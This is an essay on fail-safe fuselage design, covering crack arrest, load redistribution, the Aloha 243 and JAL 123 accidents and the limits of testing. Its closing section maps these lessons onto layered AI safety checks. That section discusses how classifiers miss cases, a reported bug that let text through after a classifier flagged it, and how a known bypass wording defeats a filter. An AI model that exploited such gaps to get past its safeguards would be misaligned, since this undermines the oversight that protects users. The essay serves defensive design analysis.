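Two American military aircraft show why fail-safe design matters. Tiffany and colleagues report that the F-111 strike aircraft eventually withstood 40,000 hours of simulated flying, ten times its intended life. Yet one failed in 1969 after 105 hours because a part had a large forging flaw. The KC-135 tanker withstood 55,000 test hours, but in service its wings suffered 28 sudden cracks, the earliest after 1,800 hours, because of badly made fastener holes. Testing had not revealed the flaws in either type. The F-111's structure was not fail-safe, and the flaw destroyed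 the aircraft. Tiffany and colleagues count the KC-135's cracks among roughly 40 incidents in which fail-safe design prevented a catastrophe.

The F-111 part was on a single load path, so no other member could take its load when it failed. Some parts, such as landing gear, are hard to duplicate. The FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) still allows safe-life design for these parts, but only if the manufacturer shows that a damage-tolerant design is impractical.

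The US Air Force's *Revised Damage Tolerance Requirements and Determination of Fail-Safety Life Limits* (2011) requires designers to treat some pairs of members as a single load path. For example, when two members share a fastener hole, one flaw at the hole can start cracks in both, so the second may fail along with the first.

A fuselage's stringers and frames are separate pieces, so a crack in one stops at that piece's edge. The skin is a continuous sheet, so a crack can run a long way through it unless designers put something in the crack's path.

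### How a crack stops

A lengthwise crack cuts across the hoop tension in the skin. The force that used to cross that line now has to go around the two ends of the crack, on top of the force already passing there. Engineers measure the severity with the stress intensity factor, K. For a crack in a wide, flat sheet it is

K = σ√(πa)

where σ is the stress in the sheet away from the crack and a is half the crack's length. While K is low, each flight lengthens the crack only slightly. When K reaches a critical value for the material, its fracture toughness, the crack suddenly runs. K rises as the crack gets longer, so a running crack in a plain sheet has no reason to stop.

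The critical length depends heavily on the alloy. AFGROW's *Residual Strength Methods-Verification*, a chapter of an online handbook for designers, reports tests on sheets up to ten feet wide. The toughness of 7075-T6, a strong aluminium alloy, was about 63, in units of a thousand psi times the square root of an inch. For 2024-T3, a typical fuselage skin alloy, it ranged from 116 to 162. For the single-aisle airliner in the previous section, with a hoop stress of 15,400 psi, the formula gives a critical crack length of about 11 inches for 7075-T6 and at least 36 inches for 2024-T3.

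Those lengths are for flat sheets. In a fuselage, the air inside pushes the edges of a crack outwards, and this bulging increases the stress at its ends. The crack therefore runs at a shorter length than the formula suggests.

To stop a spreading crack, designers attach metal bands called tear straps to the skin, around the fuselage. They usually lie under the frames, about 20 inches apart. Many designs also have shear ties, brackets that connect a frame directly to the skin. The space between two neighbouring frames is called a bay.

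AFGROW's *Crack Arrest, Fail Safe Structure* follows one failure. Drilling has left flaws 0.02 inches long in the skin, a strap and the bracket that joins them to the frame. The strap breaks first, and its load moves into the skin. The stress intensity factor, K, jumps at the skin's existing crack, which begins to grow faster. Eventually K reaches its critical value and the crack runs towards the next strap.

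That strap is intact, so it stretches as the crack opens beneath it and takes over some of the load from the skin. Less force now passes around the end of the crack, K falls below the critical value, and the crack stops. Because the strap where it started has already broken, the crack most likely runs in both directions and is two bays long when it stops at the straps on either side. It then grows slowly again with each flight, and an inspector has to find it before K reaches the critical value a second time.

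The straps are surprisingly small. Miller, Gruber and colleagues, in *Full-Scale Testing and Analysis of Fuselage Structure*, describe them with a stiffening ratio:

R = strap cross-section / (frame spacing × skin thickness)

One panel at Boeing had a ratio of 0.19, so each strap contained about a fifth as much metal as the skin of one bay. With a skin 0.040 inches thick and frames 20 inches apart, that is a band about 2.4 inches wide and 0.063 inches thick. Like frames, straps do little to relieve the hoop stress while the skin is intact, but they are effective against a crack because it reaches them as it grows.

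Shear ties may help by holding down the skin on both sides of the crack, which reduces bulging. Miller and colleagues compared two panels with long cracks and small saw cuts at the surrounding rivet holes. The panel with shear ties burst at 9.4 psi and the one without them at 9.0 psi, although the one without them had heavier straps. The researchers acknowledge that a difference this small could be due to chance.

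### How a flap lets the air out

A crack can also turn. It runs lengthwise at first because the hoop stress is about twice the lengthwise stress. Near a strap, however, the hoop stress is lower and the crack's bulging edges add lengthwise tension, so the crack may curve until it runs around the fuselage. A tongue of skin then peels outwards, which engineers call flapping, and the cabin loses pressure through the hole.

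A strap stops a crack by carrying some of the load, while a flap lets the cabin air escape, which removes the load that drives the crack lengthwise. The crew must then descend to where people can breathe, and the damaged fuselage must carry the flight loads until landing.

Miller and colleagues saw both outcomes on one panel. They made a 5-inch saw cut, raised and lowered the pressure until the crack had grown, then repaired it and started again elsewhere. A crack from a cut beside a stringer in the 0.040-inch skin turned and flapped after 950 cycles, when it was 14.8 inches long. A crack from a similar cut in the thicker skin on the other half of the panel flapped after 5,400 cycles, at about 18 inches. A crack from a cut midway between two stringers grew straight until it reached the straps, when it was 17.4 inches long. They then raised the pressure to 10.3 psi, which the regulations required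 the structure to withstand, and the crack hardly grew.

Flapping depends mainly on skin thickness. Maclin's *Performance of Fuselage Pressure Structure* reports a strong tendency to flap in skins of 0.040 inches or less and none in skins of 0.063 inches or more. Wide-body airliners have the thicker skins, so their designers have to rely on straps and frames to contain the crack.

### Where the lost load goes

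Even after a crack stops, the parts around it must carry the load that the broken part no longer carries. Suppose ten equal members share a load equally and one breaks. If the other nine share its load equally, each carries about 11 per cent more than before. If only its two neighbours take the load, each carries 50 per cent more and the other seven carry nothing extra.

The gap widens as more members break. The table gives the load on the surviving members as a multiple of what each carried originally, assuming the broken members are side by side in the middle of the row.

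| Members broken | All survivors share equally | The two nearest survivors take everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 3.0 |

Suppose also that each member can bear at most 1.5 times its share of limit load, the usual factor of safety. At limit load, the row with equal sharing can lose three members and still hold. The row where the neighbours take all of a broken member's load can lose only one, and those neighbours then have no margin left. If it loses two side by side, the load on the members on either side doubles and they break. The next pair then has to carry three times its original load, and the whole row fails.

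A fuselage falls between these two cases. The FAA lists failures in adjacent areas caused by redistributed load among the dangers designers should limit. The US Air Force says that when part of a structure with many load paths fails, the strength left depends solely on the remaining adjacent structure, so a strong member on the far side of the fuselage helps little.

When a member snaps, its load reaches the neighbouring members almost at once, and this suddenness makes them carry more than their final share for a moment. In the same way, a kitchen scale briefly reads more than the weight of a bag of flour dropped on it.

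Real members also differ in strength. The statistician Henry Daniels analysed this in 1945, in a paper on bundles of threads. In his model the threads are equally stiff but break at different loads, and the survivors always share the total equally. Number them from weakest to strongest, so that thread k has strength sₖ. By the time thread k is the weakest one left, n − k + 1 of the original n threads remain, and together they can carry (n − k + 1) × sₖ before it breaks. The strength of the bundle is the largest of these values:

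bundle strength = max over k of (n − k + 1) × sₖ

Suppose ten threads share a load equally and have strengths of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 1.9 tonnes, which add up to 14.5 tonnes. At a total load of 10 tonnes, each carries 1.0 and the weakest breaks. The other nine now carry 1.11 tonnes each, which breaks the one rated at 1.1. The remaining eight then carry 1.25 each, which breaks the one rated at 1.2, and the rest follow. The whole bundle fails at 10 tonnes, although nine of its threads could hold more than they were carrying when the first one broke.

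If the bundle instead has one thread that can hold 0.5 tonnes and nine that can hold 1.5 each, the total strength is slightly lower, at 14 tonnes. The weak thread breaks when the load reaches 5 tonnes, but the others then carry only 0.56 tonnes each and hold until the load reaches 13.5. A cascade follows when each break raises the load on the remaining threads above the strength of the weakest one left. The spare strength in the remaining threads at that moment protects the bundle, and it can't be found by adding up all the strengths beforehand.

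Daniels's model is too optimistic for a fuselage in one respect, because load in a fuselage does not spread equally. It is too pessimistic in another, because his threads carry nothing once they snap, while an overloaded aluminium part often stretches first and keeps carrying load.

### Boeing's tests with blades and saws

In the 1950s Boeing backed up its calculations for the 707 with tests. It built large half-cylinder panels, pressurized them and dropped guillotine blades through the skin. Maclin, a Boeing engineer, reports that some early combinations of skin, straps and shear ties failed and the panels burst. Boeing kept changing the design until the cracks stopped spreading. Tiffany and colleagues report that there were about 30 tests and that the longest crack that stopped was 43.6 inches long.

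The 737 was harder because its skin was only 0.036 inches thick. Boeing bonded a waffle-patterned reinforcing sheet to the inside, with straps every 10 inches. It then drove two 12-inch blades into the panels at once, one on each side of a frame, so that the frame broke along with the skin. The panels often withstood cracks 40 inches long. In one test, according to Tiffany and colleagues, the crack turned at 40 inches and opened a flap with the pressure 16 per cent above normal. Boeing repeated the result several times, at pressures up to 22 per cent above normal.

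Douglas tested a complete DC-8 fuselage under cabin pressure and simulated flight loads. Its engineers fired a 15-inch blade into the fuselage at six places with a nitrogen gun. In one test the blade cut the skin, a frame and a stringer. The crack spread across two bays, the skin opened in a flap, and the air escaped safely.

Boeing's later designs also passed, though not all to the same standard. Panels for the 747 held cracks at least one bay long but tended not to flap. The 757 and 767 designs held two-bay cracks with the middle frame cut, in tests on a full-scale fuselage that had already gone through fatigue testing to twice its design objective.

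In 1989 and 1990 Boeing built two steel-ended pressure cylinders, one the size of a narrow-body fuselage and one the size of a wide-body. Each had an opening about ten feet square for a test panel. The first panel burst violently enough to damage the cylinder, so Boeing had to redesign the connections so that a failing panel would break away cleanly.

Maclin lists nine tests of 737 panels without multiple-site damage (many small cracks in the same element). Every panel withstood a crack at least one bay long, about 20 inches, at normal pressure. Seven panels eventually flapped. Of the other two, one burst at 17 per cent above operating pressure, and one burst at a lap joint, where two sheets of skin overlap, after the testers had also cut the middle frame.

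Six tests for the 777 gave better results. All the panels held cracks of at least two bays with the middle frame cut. Two burst only after holding cracks of 55 and 58 inches, and another survived pressure 20 per cent above normal. However, these panels were experimental and may not match the aircraft Boeing later built.

Maclin concludes that every design in the programme could contain at least a one-bay crack. To contain a two-bay crack with a broken frame, a panel needed straps with a stiffening ratio of at least 19 per cent, full shear ties, or both.

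The evidence is good, but it comes from manufacturers that were trying to make their own designs pass. The many successful tests prove that straps and ties can stop a long crack. We can't tell from them how often a design would have worked at the first attempt, though the early 707 panels suggest that some would not have. The tests also used blades and saws to make a single cut in an otherwise sound panel, whereas an old fuselage may have dozens of small cracks along a row of rivets.

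A failure in service supports the laboratory results. In September 1970, a frame failed on an Aer Lingus Boeing 707, and a crack in the skin grew to 40 inches before it stopped. The cabin lost pressure, but the fuselage held together. Tiffany and colleagues cite this as proof that the 707 was fail-safe.

Engineers can also predict where a crack will stop. The Douglas engineer Thomas Swift and a colleague tested flat panels 120 inches wide, with frames, longerons and sometimes extra straps. According to AFGROW, their calculations were mostly within 5 per cent of the measurements. Engineers need such calculations because they can't test every part of every new design by driving a blade into it.

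### How strong must the damaged fuselage be?

A fuselage with a broken part might hold together on a calm day but fail in a gust, so the regulations specify the load it must still carry. American rules introduced a fail-safe option in 1956. The US Air Force sums up the requirement as 80 per cent of limit load multiplied by 1.15, which comes to 92 per cent of limit load. The 1.15 was a dynamic factor to allow for the jolt when a load path breaks.

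The 1964 version of the FAA's *Fatigue evaluation of flight structure* applied the figure of 80 per cent only to two sets of loads, which act mainly on the tail. For manoeuvres, the damaged aircraft had to withstand twice the lift of level flight, which is also 80 per cent of limit load if the limit is 2.5 times level-flight lift. For gusts, the rule listed gust speeds, such as 33 feet per second for an aircraft flying at cruising speed at heights up to 20,000 feet. Normal cabin pressure had to act at the same time. The manufacturer multiplied the loads by 1.15 unless it had accounted for the dynamic effect in some other way.

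The present requirement is simpler and slightly stricter. Under the FAA's 2011 guidance, a damaged structure must withstand the full design limit loads. These count as ultimate loads, so the manufacturer does not have to add the usual 50 per cent margin. Young gives a range of 80 to 100 per cent for fail-safe strength because it covers both the old rule and the new one.

In the ten-member example, if the two neighbours take all of the broken member's load, each would carry 1.38 times its normal share of limit load under the old rule and 1.5 times under the new one. The load under the new rule would use up the whole factor of safety.

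The FAA makes an exception for sudden, obvious damage, such as a piece of a broken engine going through the cabin wall. The crew will know about it and land, so the fuselage only has to withstand the greatest load expected during the rest of that flight.

The US Air Force also switched to full limit load and dropped the 1.15 factor. In its view, the old rule's percentage was a less serious weakness than its failure to address how long an aircraft could safely fly with a broken load path, or whether neighbouring parts might also be cracking. The Air Force now requires the remaining structure to bear limit load from the moment a part fails until someone repairs it.

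None of this requires a manufacturer to provide more than one load path. Tiffany and colleagues say that when the FAA introduced damage tolerance in 1978, it accidentally left out the explicit requirement for fail-safe design. Under the amended rule, a single load path could qualify if inspections would find a crack in time. The FAA's guidance gives "high priority" to multiple load paths, but it is not binding. In 2010 Tiffany and colleagues were still calling for an explicit rule, and wrote that in the meantime safety depended partly on manufacturers' own standards. A typical standard requires the fuselage to survive a severed frame and strap plus a crack across the two adjacent bays.

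Meeting those voluntary standards adds weight and expense. *Damage Tolerance Capability* notes that most wide-body airliners can withstand a two-bay crack with a broken central stiffener, but describes a general trend towards lower safety levels in newer designs to save weight and assembly costs.

Badly chosen rules can have the same effect. In 1974 the US Air Force began requiring essentially the same crack-growth analysis for structures with several load paths as for those with one, so manufacturers gained nothing in certification by adding load paths. By the Air Force's own account, this discouraged fail-safe design, and no aircraft has ever been certified as fail-safe under those requirements.

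## How can a structure with many load paths fail all at once?

Boeing's guillotine tests used new panels, in which the parts around the cut were sound and could take over the lost load. In an old aircraft, adjacent parts have been through the same number of flights under much the same stress, so if one has cracked from fatigue, the parts beside it have probably started to crack too.

A structure with all its load paths intact can still collapse when one member breaks, if the neighbouring members have lost even a little strength. In the earlier row of ten members, a broken member's load passes to the two beside it. At limit load, each of those two then carries 1.5 times its normal share, which is the most it can bear at full strength. If fatigue has taken a tenth of their strength, they can bear only 1.35 times their normal share, so they break as well. The next pair then has to carry 2.5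 times its normal share, and the whole row fails.

Multiple-site damage consists of small cracks in one element, such as along a row of rivet holes. Multiple-element damage consists of similar cracks in several neighbouring elements, such as a run of frames. Either can develop into widespread fatigue damage, meaning that the structure no longer has its required residual strength. Ageing is then a common cause of failure because it weakens many load paths together. Extra load paths give little protection against it, just as extra AI checks give little protection if they all miss the same cases.

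### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands with 95 people on board. At 24,000 feet, about 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore away behind the front door. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report*, a flight attendant was lost overboard and eight other people were seriously injured. Hashmi recounts in *Revisiting Aloha Airline Flight 243* that the captain saw "blue sky where the first class ceiling had been". The crew landed on Maui 12 minutes later.

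The aircraft was 19 years old and had made 89,680 flights, more than any other 737 except one. The flights averaged only 24 minutes. Each one pressurized the cabin, although the pressure difference never reached its maximum on such short flights.

The failure probably began at a lap joint, where the upper skin panel overlapped the lower one by about three inches, with adhesive between them and three rows of rivets through both. On the first 291 aircraft of the type, including this one, Boeing intended the adhesive to carry the hoop tension between the panels. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* explains why it often did not. The adhesive came on a cloth that workers had to keep at dry-ice temperature until shortly before use. Sometimes moisture condensed in the joint or the adhesive set too early, so some areas bonded poorly and others not at all. Water then seeped in and corroded the metal, and the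 corrosion pushed the panels further apart.

Where the adhesive failed, the rivets had to carry the tension. Their heads sat flush with the skin in cone-shaped holes. The skin was so thin that the cone went through the whole upper sheet and left a knife edge at the bottom, where stress concentrated. The rivets gave the joint a second load path, but using it started cracks in the skin around them. The cracks started at many holes in the row because every hole had the same shape and carried a similar load.

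These cracks grew slowly. The NTSB (1989) described five of the largest cracks its laboratory found in another lap joint of the same aircraft. They were 0.110 to 0.154 inches long and had grown by less than 0.020 inches over the last 2,624 flights. At that pace, a crack would take more than 130,000 flights to grow an inch.

Cracks can also lengthen by joining. Suppose the rivets are an inch apart, and each hole with its two cracks spans 0.36 inches. When the metal between two holes tears, the holes and their cracks become one crack 1.36 inches long. The stress intensity factor, K, nearly doubles, by the formula for a crack in a wide sheet. If ten holes join, the crack is 9.36 inches long and K is about five times the original. Each tear puts more load on the next strip of metal, which has cracks of its own.

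The NTSB concluded that many cracks along a joint on the left side had linked up quickly in this way. A passenger had seen a crack in that joint while boarding but did not mention it until after the accident.

The 737's tear straps should have stopped the crack or turned it so that a flap of skin opened. The NTSB gave two possible reasons why they didn't, and thought that both might have applied. The skin may have been so cracked that a crack reaching a strap met weakened metal on the other side. The straps may also have come loose from the skin. A strap can relieve a crack only if the skin can pass load to it. Airlines had been reporting loose straps since 1974. If loose straps did contribute, failed bonds both started the cracks and disabled the parts meant to stop them.

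Confidence in the straps had also weakened the inspections. When engineers drew up a special inspection programme for older 737s, they left out the thinnest fuselage skin because they assumed that a long crack there would open a flap that everyone would notice. The programme therefore could not catch a crack in that skin that ran on without opening a flap.

In 1987 the FAA ordered inspections of the lap joints, but only along one stringer on each side of the fuselage. Boeing's bulletin had covered more joints, including the one that later failed. Where Aloha did inspect, it missed cracks that its equipment should have found. The NTSB named the airline's maintenance programme as the probable cause of the accident and the narrow scope of the FAA's order as a contributing factor.

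The NTSB had to partly infer how the roof came off because searchers never recovered the piece where the failure began. It worked from the rest of the aircraft, other aircraft in Aloha's fleet and the history of the joint. Hashmi also discusses a rival theory by Matt Austin, in which a small section opened first, the escaping air trapped the flight attendant in the hole, and the sudden blockage caused a pressure surge that tore off the roof. If Austin is right, the straps may have worked at first. The official explanation is better supported, but the case that small cracks can defeat tear straps should not rest on this accident alone.

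### What small cracks do to a large one

Boeing first studied the effect in flat panels, which were quicker to test than curved ones. According to Maclin, engineers cut a large crack in plain sheet, in a row of holes where the fasteners transferred no load, and in the top rivet row of a lap joint. All three arrangements had about the same strength. The engineers then made tiny saw cuts at the holes ahead of the large crack in the lap joint, and the joint's strength fell rapidly as the cuts got longer. Cracks under 0.03 inches at every hole significantly reduced its strength. Aloha's inspectors, using electrical probes after the accident, could not detect cracks shorter than 0.08 inches.

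Maclin treats the flat-panel results as approximate. Boeing then tested curved 737 panels under pressure. A lap joint with riveted straps and no small cracks held a two-bay crack, about 40 inches long, and then opened a flap. A joint with the same kind of straps but added multiple-site damage held only a one-bay crack before it burst. Another damaged joint, with bonded straps, also burst after one bay. These are only three panels, and the added damage was severe, which Maclin calls "perhaps unrealistic".

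Naturally grown cracks were less harmful. Boeing took the rear fuselage of a retired 737 that had made 59,000 flights and pressurized it repeatedly until cracks developed along a lap joint. They grew into a two-bay crack, which opened a flap and let the air out safely. The same had happened in one bay of a 707 during its original fatigue test. The cracks in the retired 737 varied in size, whereas the saw cuts had weakened every hole. Maclin worries that natural cracks might be more uniform in an unlucky aircraft. Boeing therefore does not count on flapping at lap joints and relies on inspectors to find the cracks before they link.

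Samavedam, Hoadley and Thomson (1993), in *Full-Scale Testing and Analysis of Curved Aircraft Fuselage Panels*, measured the loss of strength more directly. Their panels were ten feet long, with skin 0.040 inches thick, tear straps every 10 inches and no adhesive in the lap joint. Each had a long crack in the upper rivet row. Half of the panels in the comparison also had cracks about 0.1 inches long at the next five rivets on both sides. The researchers raised the pressure and recorded when the long crack had grown by a total of 0.1 inches, which usually marked the start of rapid cracking, and when the tear straps in the middle of the panel broke.

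| Length of main crack | Growth of 0.1 inches, without small cracks | Growth of 0.1 inches, with small cracks | Straps broke, without small cracks | Straps broke, with small cracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.4 inches | 8.6 psi | 7.5 psi | 9.4 psi | 10.5 psi |
| 29.4 inches | 6.9 psi | 6.1 psi | 8.1 psi | 8.7 psi |
| 35.4 inches | 6.1 psi | 5.9 psi | 7.4 psi | 7.8 psi |

With the shortest main crack, rapid cracking began at a pressure about 1 psi lower when the small cracks were present, a loss the researchers round to 15 per cent. The loss matters because a main crack of that length had already reduced the panel's strength to about normal cabin pressure. With the longest main crack, the loss was only 0.2 psi.

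For the two shorter main cracks, the smaller area of metal ahead of the crack explains most of the loss. The first strip of metal ahead of the main crack had a cross-section of 0.0292 square inches in a panel without small cracks and 0.0256 in a panel with them. The ratio is 0.88, close to the ratio of the pressures.

In all three pairs, however, the straps broke at a higher pressure in the panel with small cracks. With only one panel of each kind, this may be chance. The tests are therefore good evidence that small cracks make a long crack start to run sooner, but not that they lower the pressure at which the whole panel fails.

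The straps did not always stop the crack either. In several tests it broke through the nearest straps and stopped only at the next ones. The researchers warn that pressure in the test rig dropped as the crack opened, and that the crack might have kept going in a real cabin, where pressure lasts longer. However, one of the panels with small cracks did open a flap.

They also tested a panel with no initial cracks, again without adhesive in the joint, to see how multiple-site damage develops. They raised and lowered the pressure 75,000 times before finding the first microscopic cracks. Inspectors found the first broken strip of metal between two rivets at cycle 113,816, after more than 98 per cent of the panel's life had passed. The panel ruptured across some 30 rivets fewer than 2,000 cycles later, at cycle 115,755.

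The rupture came in the lower rivet row, although engineers considered the upper row critical. Samavedam and colleagues suspect that two features of their test explain this. The lower skin bent more in the rig than it would in a real fuselage, and the holes in the upper skin had blunter edges than those on old aircraft, which may have delayed cracking there.

### One event or one supplier can reach every path

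Load paths can also fail together because they are in the same place. On 12 August 1985, about 12 minutes after Japan Airlines Flight 123 left Tokyo, the pressure bulkhead at the back of the Boeing 747's cabin burst. According to the FAA, workers had repaired it improperly several years earlier. Fatigue cracks had then grown unnoticed in the repair and defeated the bulkhead's fail-safe design.

The burst sent cabin air into the unpressurized tail, where it blew off the rudder and much of the fin. It also severed the lines of all four hydraulic systems, which use fluid under pressure to move the aircraft's control surfaces. The 747 had four so that pilots could keep control if some failed. The crew kept the aircraft in the air for about half an hour before it hit a mountain, killing 520 of the 524 people on board.

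The four systems protected the aircraft against a leak or a broken pump in one of them, but not against an event in the tail that could damage all four sets of lines. Multiplying the chances of four separate failures would have given a tiny risk, but it would have left out the chance that a bulkhead failure would disable all four systems at once.

A shared supplier can create a similar dependence long before anything breaks. In September 2026, Airbus confirmed a defect in the protective coating on stringers in some A321neo airliners. The stringers are in the lower front fuselage, where moisture collects. *Airbus identifies A321neo quality defect but says no safety risk* (Lampert, Méndez and Dey, 2026) reports that the defect affected about 500 aircraft, half of them already in service. *Airbus probes A321neo flaw as repair plan eases disruption* (Hepher and Segreti, 2026) reports that a technician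 scraped paint off a part and found gaps in the anti-corrosion primer underneath.

No one has linked the defect to a structural failure. Airbus calls it a quality issue and says the aircraft can keep flying. *Airbus confirms coating defect on A321neo* (Corry, 2026) reports that the European regulator also found no immediate safety concern. Corrosion takes time, and Hepher and Segreti report that airlines will have two years to repair the defect. Airways Magazine's *Airbus Traces A321neo Stringer Coating Flaw to a Supplier* says workers can recoat the stringers without dismantling them.

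The defect is relevant because of how it spread. Airbus has two suppliers for that section of the fuselage, its own subsidiary and the Italian company Leonardo. But people familiar with the matter told Hepher and Segreti that Leonardo uses a single firm for the coatings. A fault in that firm's work can affect many stringers in one aircraft and the same stringers in hundreds of others. If nobody had found the defect, corrosion might eventually have weakened neighbouring load paths at the same time. More stringers coated by the same firm would not have reduced that risk.

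### A limit on the tested life

After the Aloha accident, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers test every new type of jet airliner to at least twice its expected economic life, to find widespread fatigue damage before it appeared in service. The FAA later amended its design rules to require enough full-scale test evidence that such damage will not occur within an aircraft's design service goal, the period of use the manufacturer designs it for.

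In 2010 the FAA added a limit of validity, which is the number of flights, flight hours or both up to which the manufacturer has shown that widespread fatigue damage will not occur. An airline may not operate the aircraft beyond that limit unless the FAA approves a higher one based on new evidence. The rule brings back part of the safe-life approach. An airline may have to retire even a fuselage with dozens of load paths after a fixed number of flights or flight hours, because at some age engineers can no longer assume that the parts around a broken one are sound.

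The limit is reliable only if the test represents the aircraft in service. As a rough illustration, halving the life of Samavedam and colleagues' uncracked panel gives a limit of about 58,000 flights, over 30,000 fewer than the Aloha aircraft had made. But this panel had no adhesive in its joint. A panel with perfect adhesive would probably have lasted longer and supported a higher limit, which would have been too high for aircraft whose adhesive had failed. Testing a new specimen in a dry building also leaves out the effects of years of sea air.

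For this reason, in addition to the limit, the FAA required airlines to control corrosion and assess old repairs to pressurized fuselages, and it ordered the replacement of certain areas of skin at the 737's lap joints. These measures deal with kinds of damage that engineers now know about. It is harder to say whether any testing programme could have revealed that damage in advance.

### Could testing have foreseen Aloha?

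The sociologist John Downer argued in a 2011 article, *"737-Cabriolet"*, that testing cannot prevent every accident. Every test differs from real use in countless ways, and engineers need a theory of how the structure works to decide which differences matter. That theory is never complete, so some false assumptions will survive any finite number of tests, even when competent people had good reasons to believe them. Downer calls the resulting accidents "epistemic accidents" because they come from the limits of knowledge.

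Downer contrasts these accidents with the "normal accidents" described by another sociologist, Charles Perrow. In Perrow's theory, small faults combine in unexpected ways because a system is complex and its parts affect one another quickly. A nuclear power station is the usual example. The joint on the Aloha aircraft was two sheets of metal, some adhesive and some rivets. If Downer is right, a simpler system would not have prevented the accident, because the engineers were mistaken about how the materials would behave.

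The history of the 737 fits this argument. Boeing's tests of small samples and large panels had found nothing wrong with the adhesive. The FAA notes that several tests and the fleet's record had also seemed to confirm that a long crack would stop or open a flap. Boeing had tested that belief more thoroughly than most engineering assumptions are tested. But in those tests, blades had cut sound metal, and nobody had shown that the result would hold for a joint with a crack at every rivet.

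The main objection is that there were plenty of warnings. Airlines first reported corrosion in the joints in 1970. In 1972 Boeing told operators to look for it, and in 1974 it told them to look for fatigue cracks. In 1981 another 737 broke up over Taiwan, probably because of extensive corrosion in its lower fuselage. Aloha had found a 7.5-inch crack in the same lap joint of a different aircraft. The NTSB concluded that Aloha had enough information to find and repair the damage.

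A defender of Downer can answer that these warnings were about corrosion and cracks, which everyone accepted could happen, and did not show that the straps would fail to contain a crack. According to the FAA, people in the industry knew the joint's history at the time but did not fully understand what it implied. After an accident, it is also easier to tell which warnings mattered.

A second objection, harder to answer, is that Boeing could have exposed the false assumption with an experiment that needed no new science. It already had panels, saws and a way to pressurize the panels, and it later got the result by adding small cuts to a row of holes. It also had a reason to try, since multiple-site damage had appeared in the 707's fatigue test. Maclin writes that Boeing had relied on that test and was uncertain what more severe damage would do, which is a question it could have tested.

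The Aloha accident therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Downer's. A successful test is evidence only for the conditions it included, and even careful engineers can leave out an important one. The accident does not show that this failure was unforeseeable. Downer may still be right that some false assumption will always remain, since each new experiment leaves things out, but a single accident cannot prove that.

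An assumption that nobody thinks to test need not cause a disaster if another safeguard does not depend on it. Regular inspection of the lap joints could have found the cracks whether or not the straps worked, but the special inspection programme left out that skin because its planners trusted the straps.

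## What in an AI system corresponds to a load, a load path and damage?

The lessons from fuselages can apply to an AI system only if the main structural terms have counterparts in it. The table lists the most natural counterparts.

| Fuselage | AI system |
|---|---|
| Load | Harmful requests from users, or harmful actions that the model itself begins |
| Load path | The steps from detecting a harmful case to stopping it |
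| Load sharing | Several checks that divide the cases among them or add up their scores |
| Damage | A check that is off, disconnected or easy to get past |
| Residual strength | The overall miss rate after the loss of one check |
| Limit load | The worst attack the developer expects |
| Factor of safety | Blocking some requests that are probably harmless |
| Weight | Computing costs and false alarms |

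### Load, load path and damage

Safety checks can't share an AI system's load the way the parts of a structure share a force. A stringer can carry a third of a pull while its neighbours carry the rest, but a filter either blocks a request for help with a virus or lets it through.

The counterpart of a fuselage's strength is a check's miss rate, which is not a limit below which the check reliably holds. A sound fuselage holds practically every time the load is below its strength, but a check with a miss rate of 10 per cent lets through one harmful case in ten even when it is working normally.

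The comparison is closer where a layer has limited capacity, because a lost part then passes its load to the rest. If ten reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations a day and five of them leave, the others have to read 200 each instead of 100, and they may start to make more mistakes. An automatic filter with enough computing power doesn't have this problem, because it responds to a given request the same way whether or not the filter before it is working.

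The load path translates better. Just as a force has to pass through every joint on its way, an alarm has to reach something that can act on it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, requires, as a condition of layering, that an alarm trigger a component with the authority and enough time to intervene.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a broken connection of this kind while testing filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. The classifier worked, but the part that should have stopped the text did not. The loose tear straps on the Aloha 737 may have failed in the same way.

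A missing layer is an obvious counterpart to damage, as when Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike metal, a layer can also become useless without changing, because of what someone has learned about it. Once someone has found a wording that a filter misses, the filter's miss rate for anyone who knows the wording is close to 100 per cent.

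### Strengths add, but miss rates multiply

Three stringers that can each hold one tonne can hold three tonnes together if they share the load equally. Safety checks combine differently when each one examines every case and any one can block it. If their failures are independent, their miss rates multiply, as in the earlier example of ten techniques.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this rule for any number of layers and argues that everyone recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth". An example with three checks, each with a miss rate of 10 per cent, gives some idea of a layer's value.

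Suppose three checks each cover a different third of the threats, such as biology, hacking and fraud. Each misses a tenth of its third, so the overall miss rate is 10 per cent. If one check stops working, its whole third gets through, along with a tenth of the other two thirds, and the miss rate rises to 40 per cent.

If all three checks cover all the threats and fail independently, the overall miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Losing one check raises it to 1 per cent.

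| Checks working | Each covers a third of the threats | All cover everything, independent failures | All cover everything, identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Two | 40% | 1% | 10% |
| One | 70% | 10% | 10% |

Real checks with full coverage lie somewhere between the last two columns.

Dividing the threats among filters provides no redundancy, although it looks the most like load sharing. When a stringer breaks, equilibrium forces its neighbours to take over its load, but a hacking filter does not start catching requests about biological viruses because the biology filter has failed. Vickers divided the loads in the high-altitude Wellington in the same way, with a separate pressure cabin, lattice and fabric.

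With overlapping coverage, each check does the whole job, as if a fuselage had three complete skins, one inside another. That would be far too heavy for an aircraft. Extra software checks add no weight, but they use computing power and block some harmless requests.

If each of the three overlapping checks has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and their false alarms are also independent, at least one check will flag 2.97 per cent of harmless requests (1 − 0.99³), or about 29,700 in every million. With divided coverage, the false-alarm rate could stay at 1 per cent if each request went only to the check for its subject.

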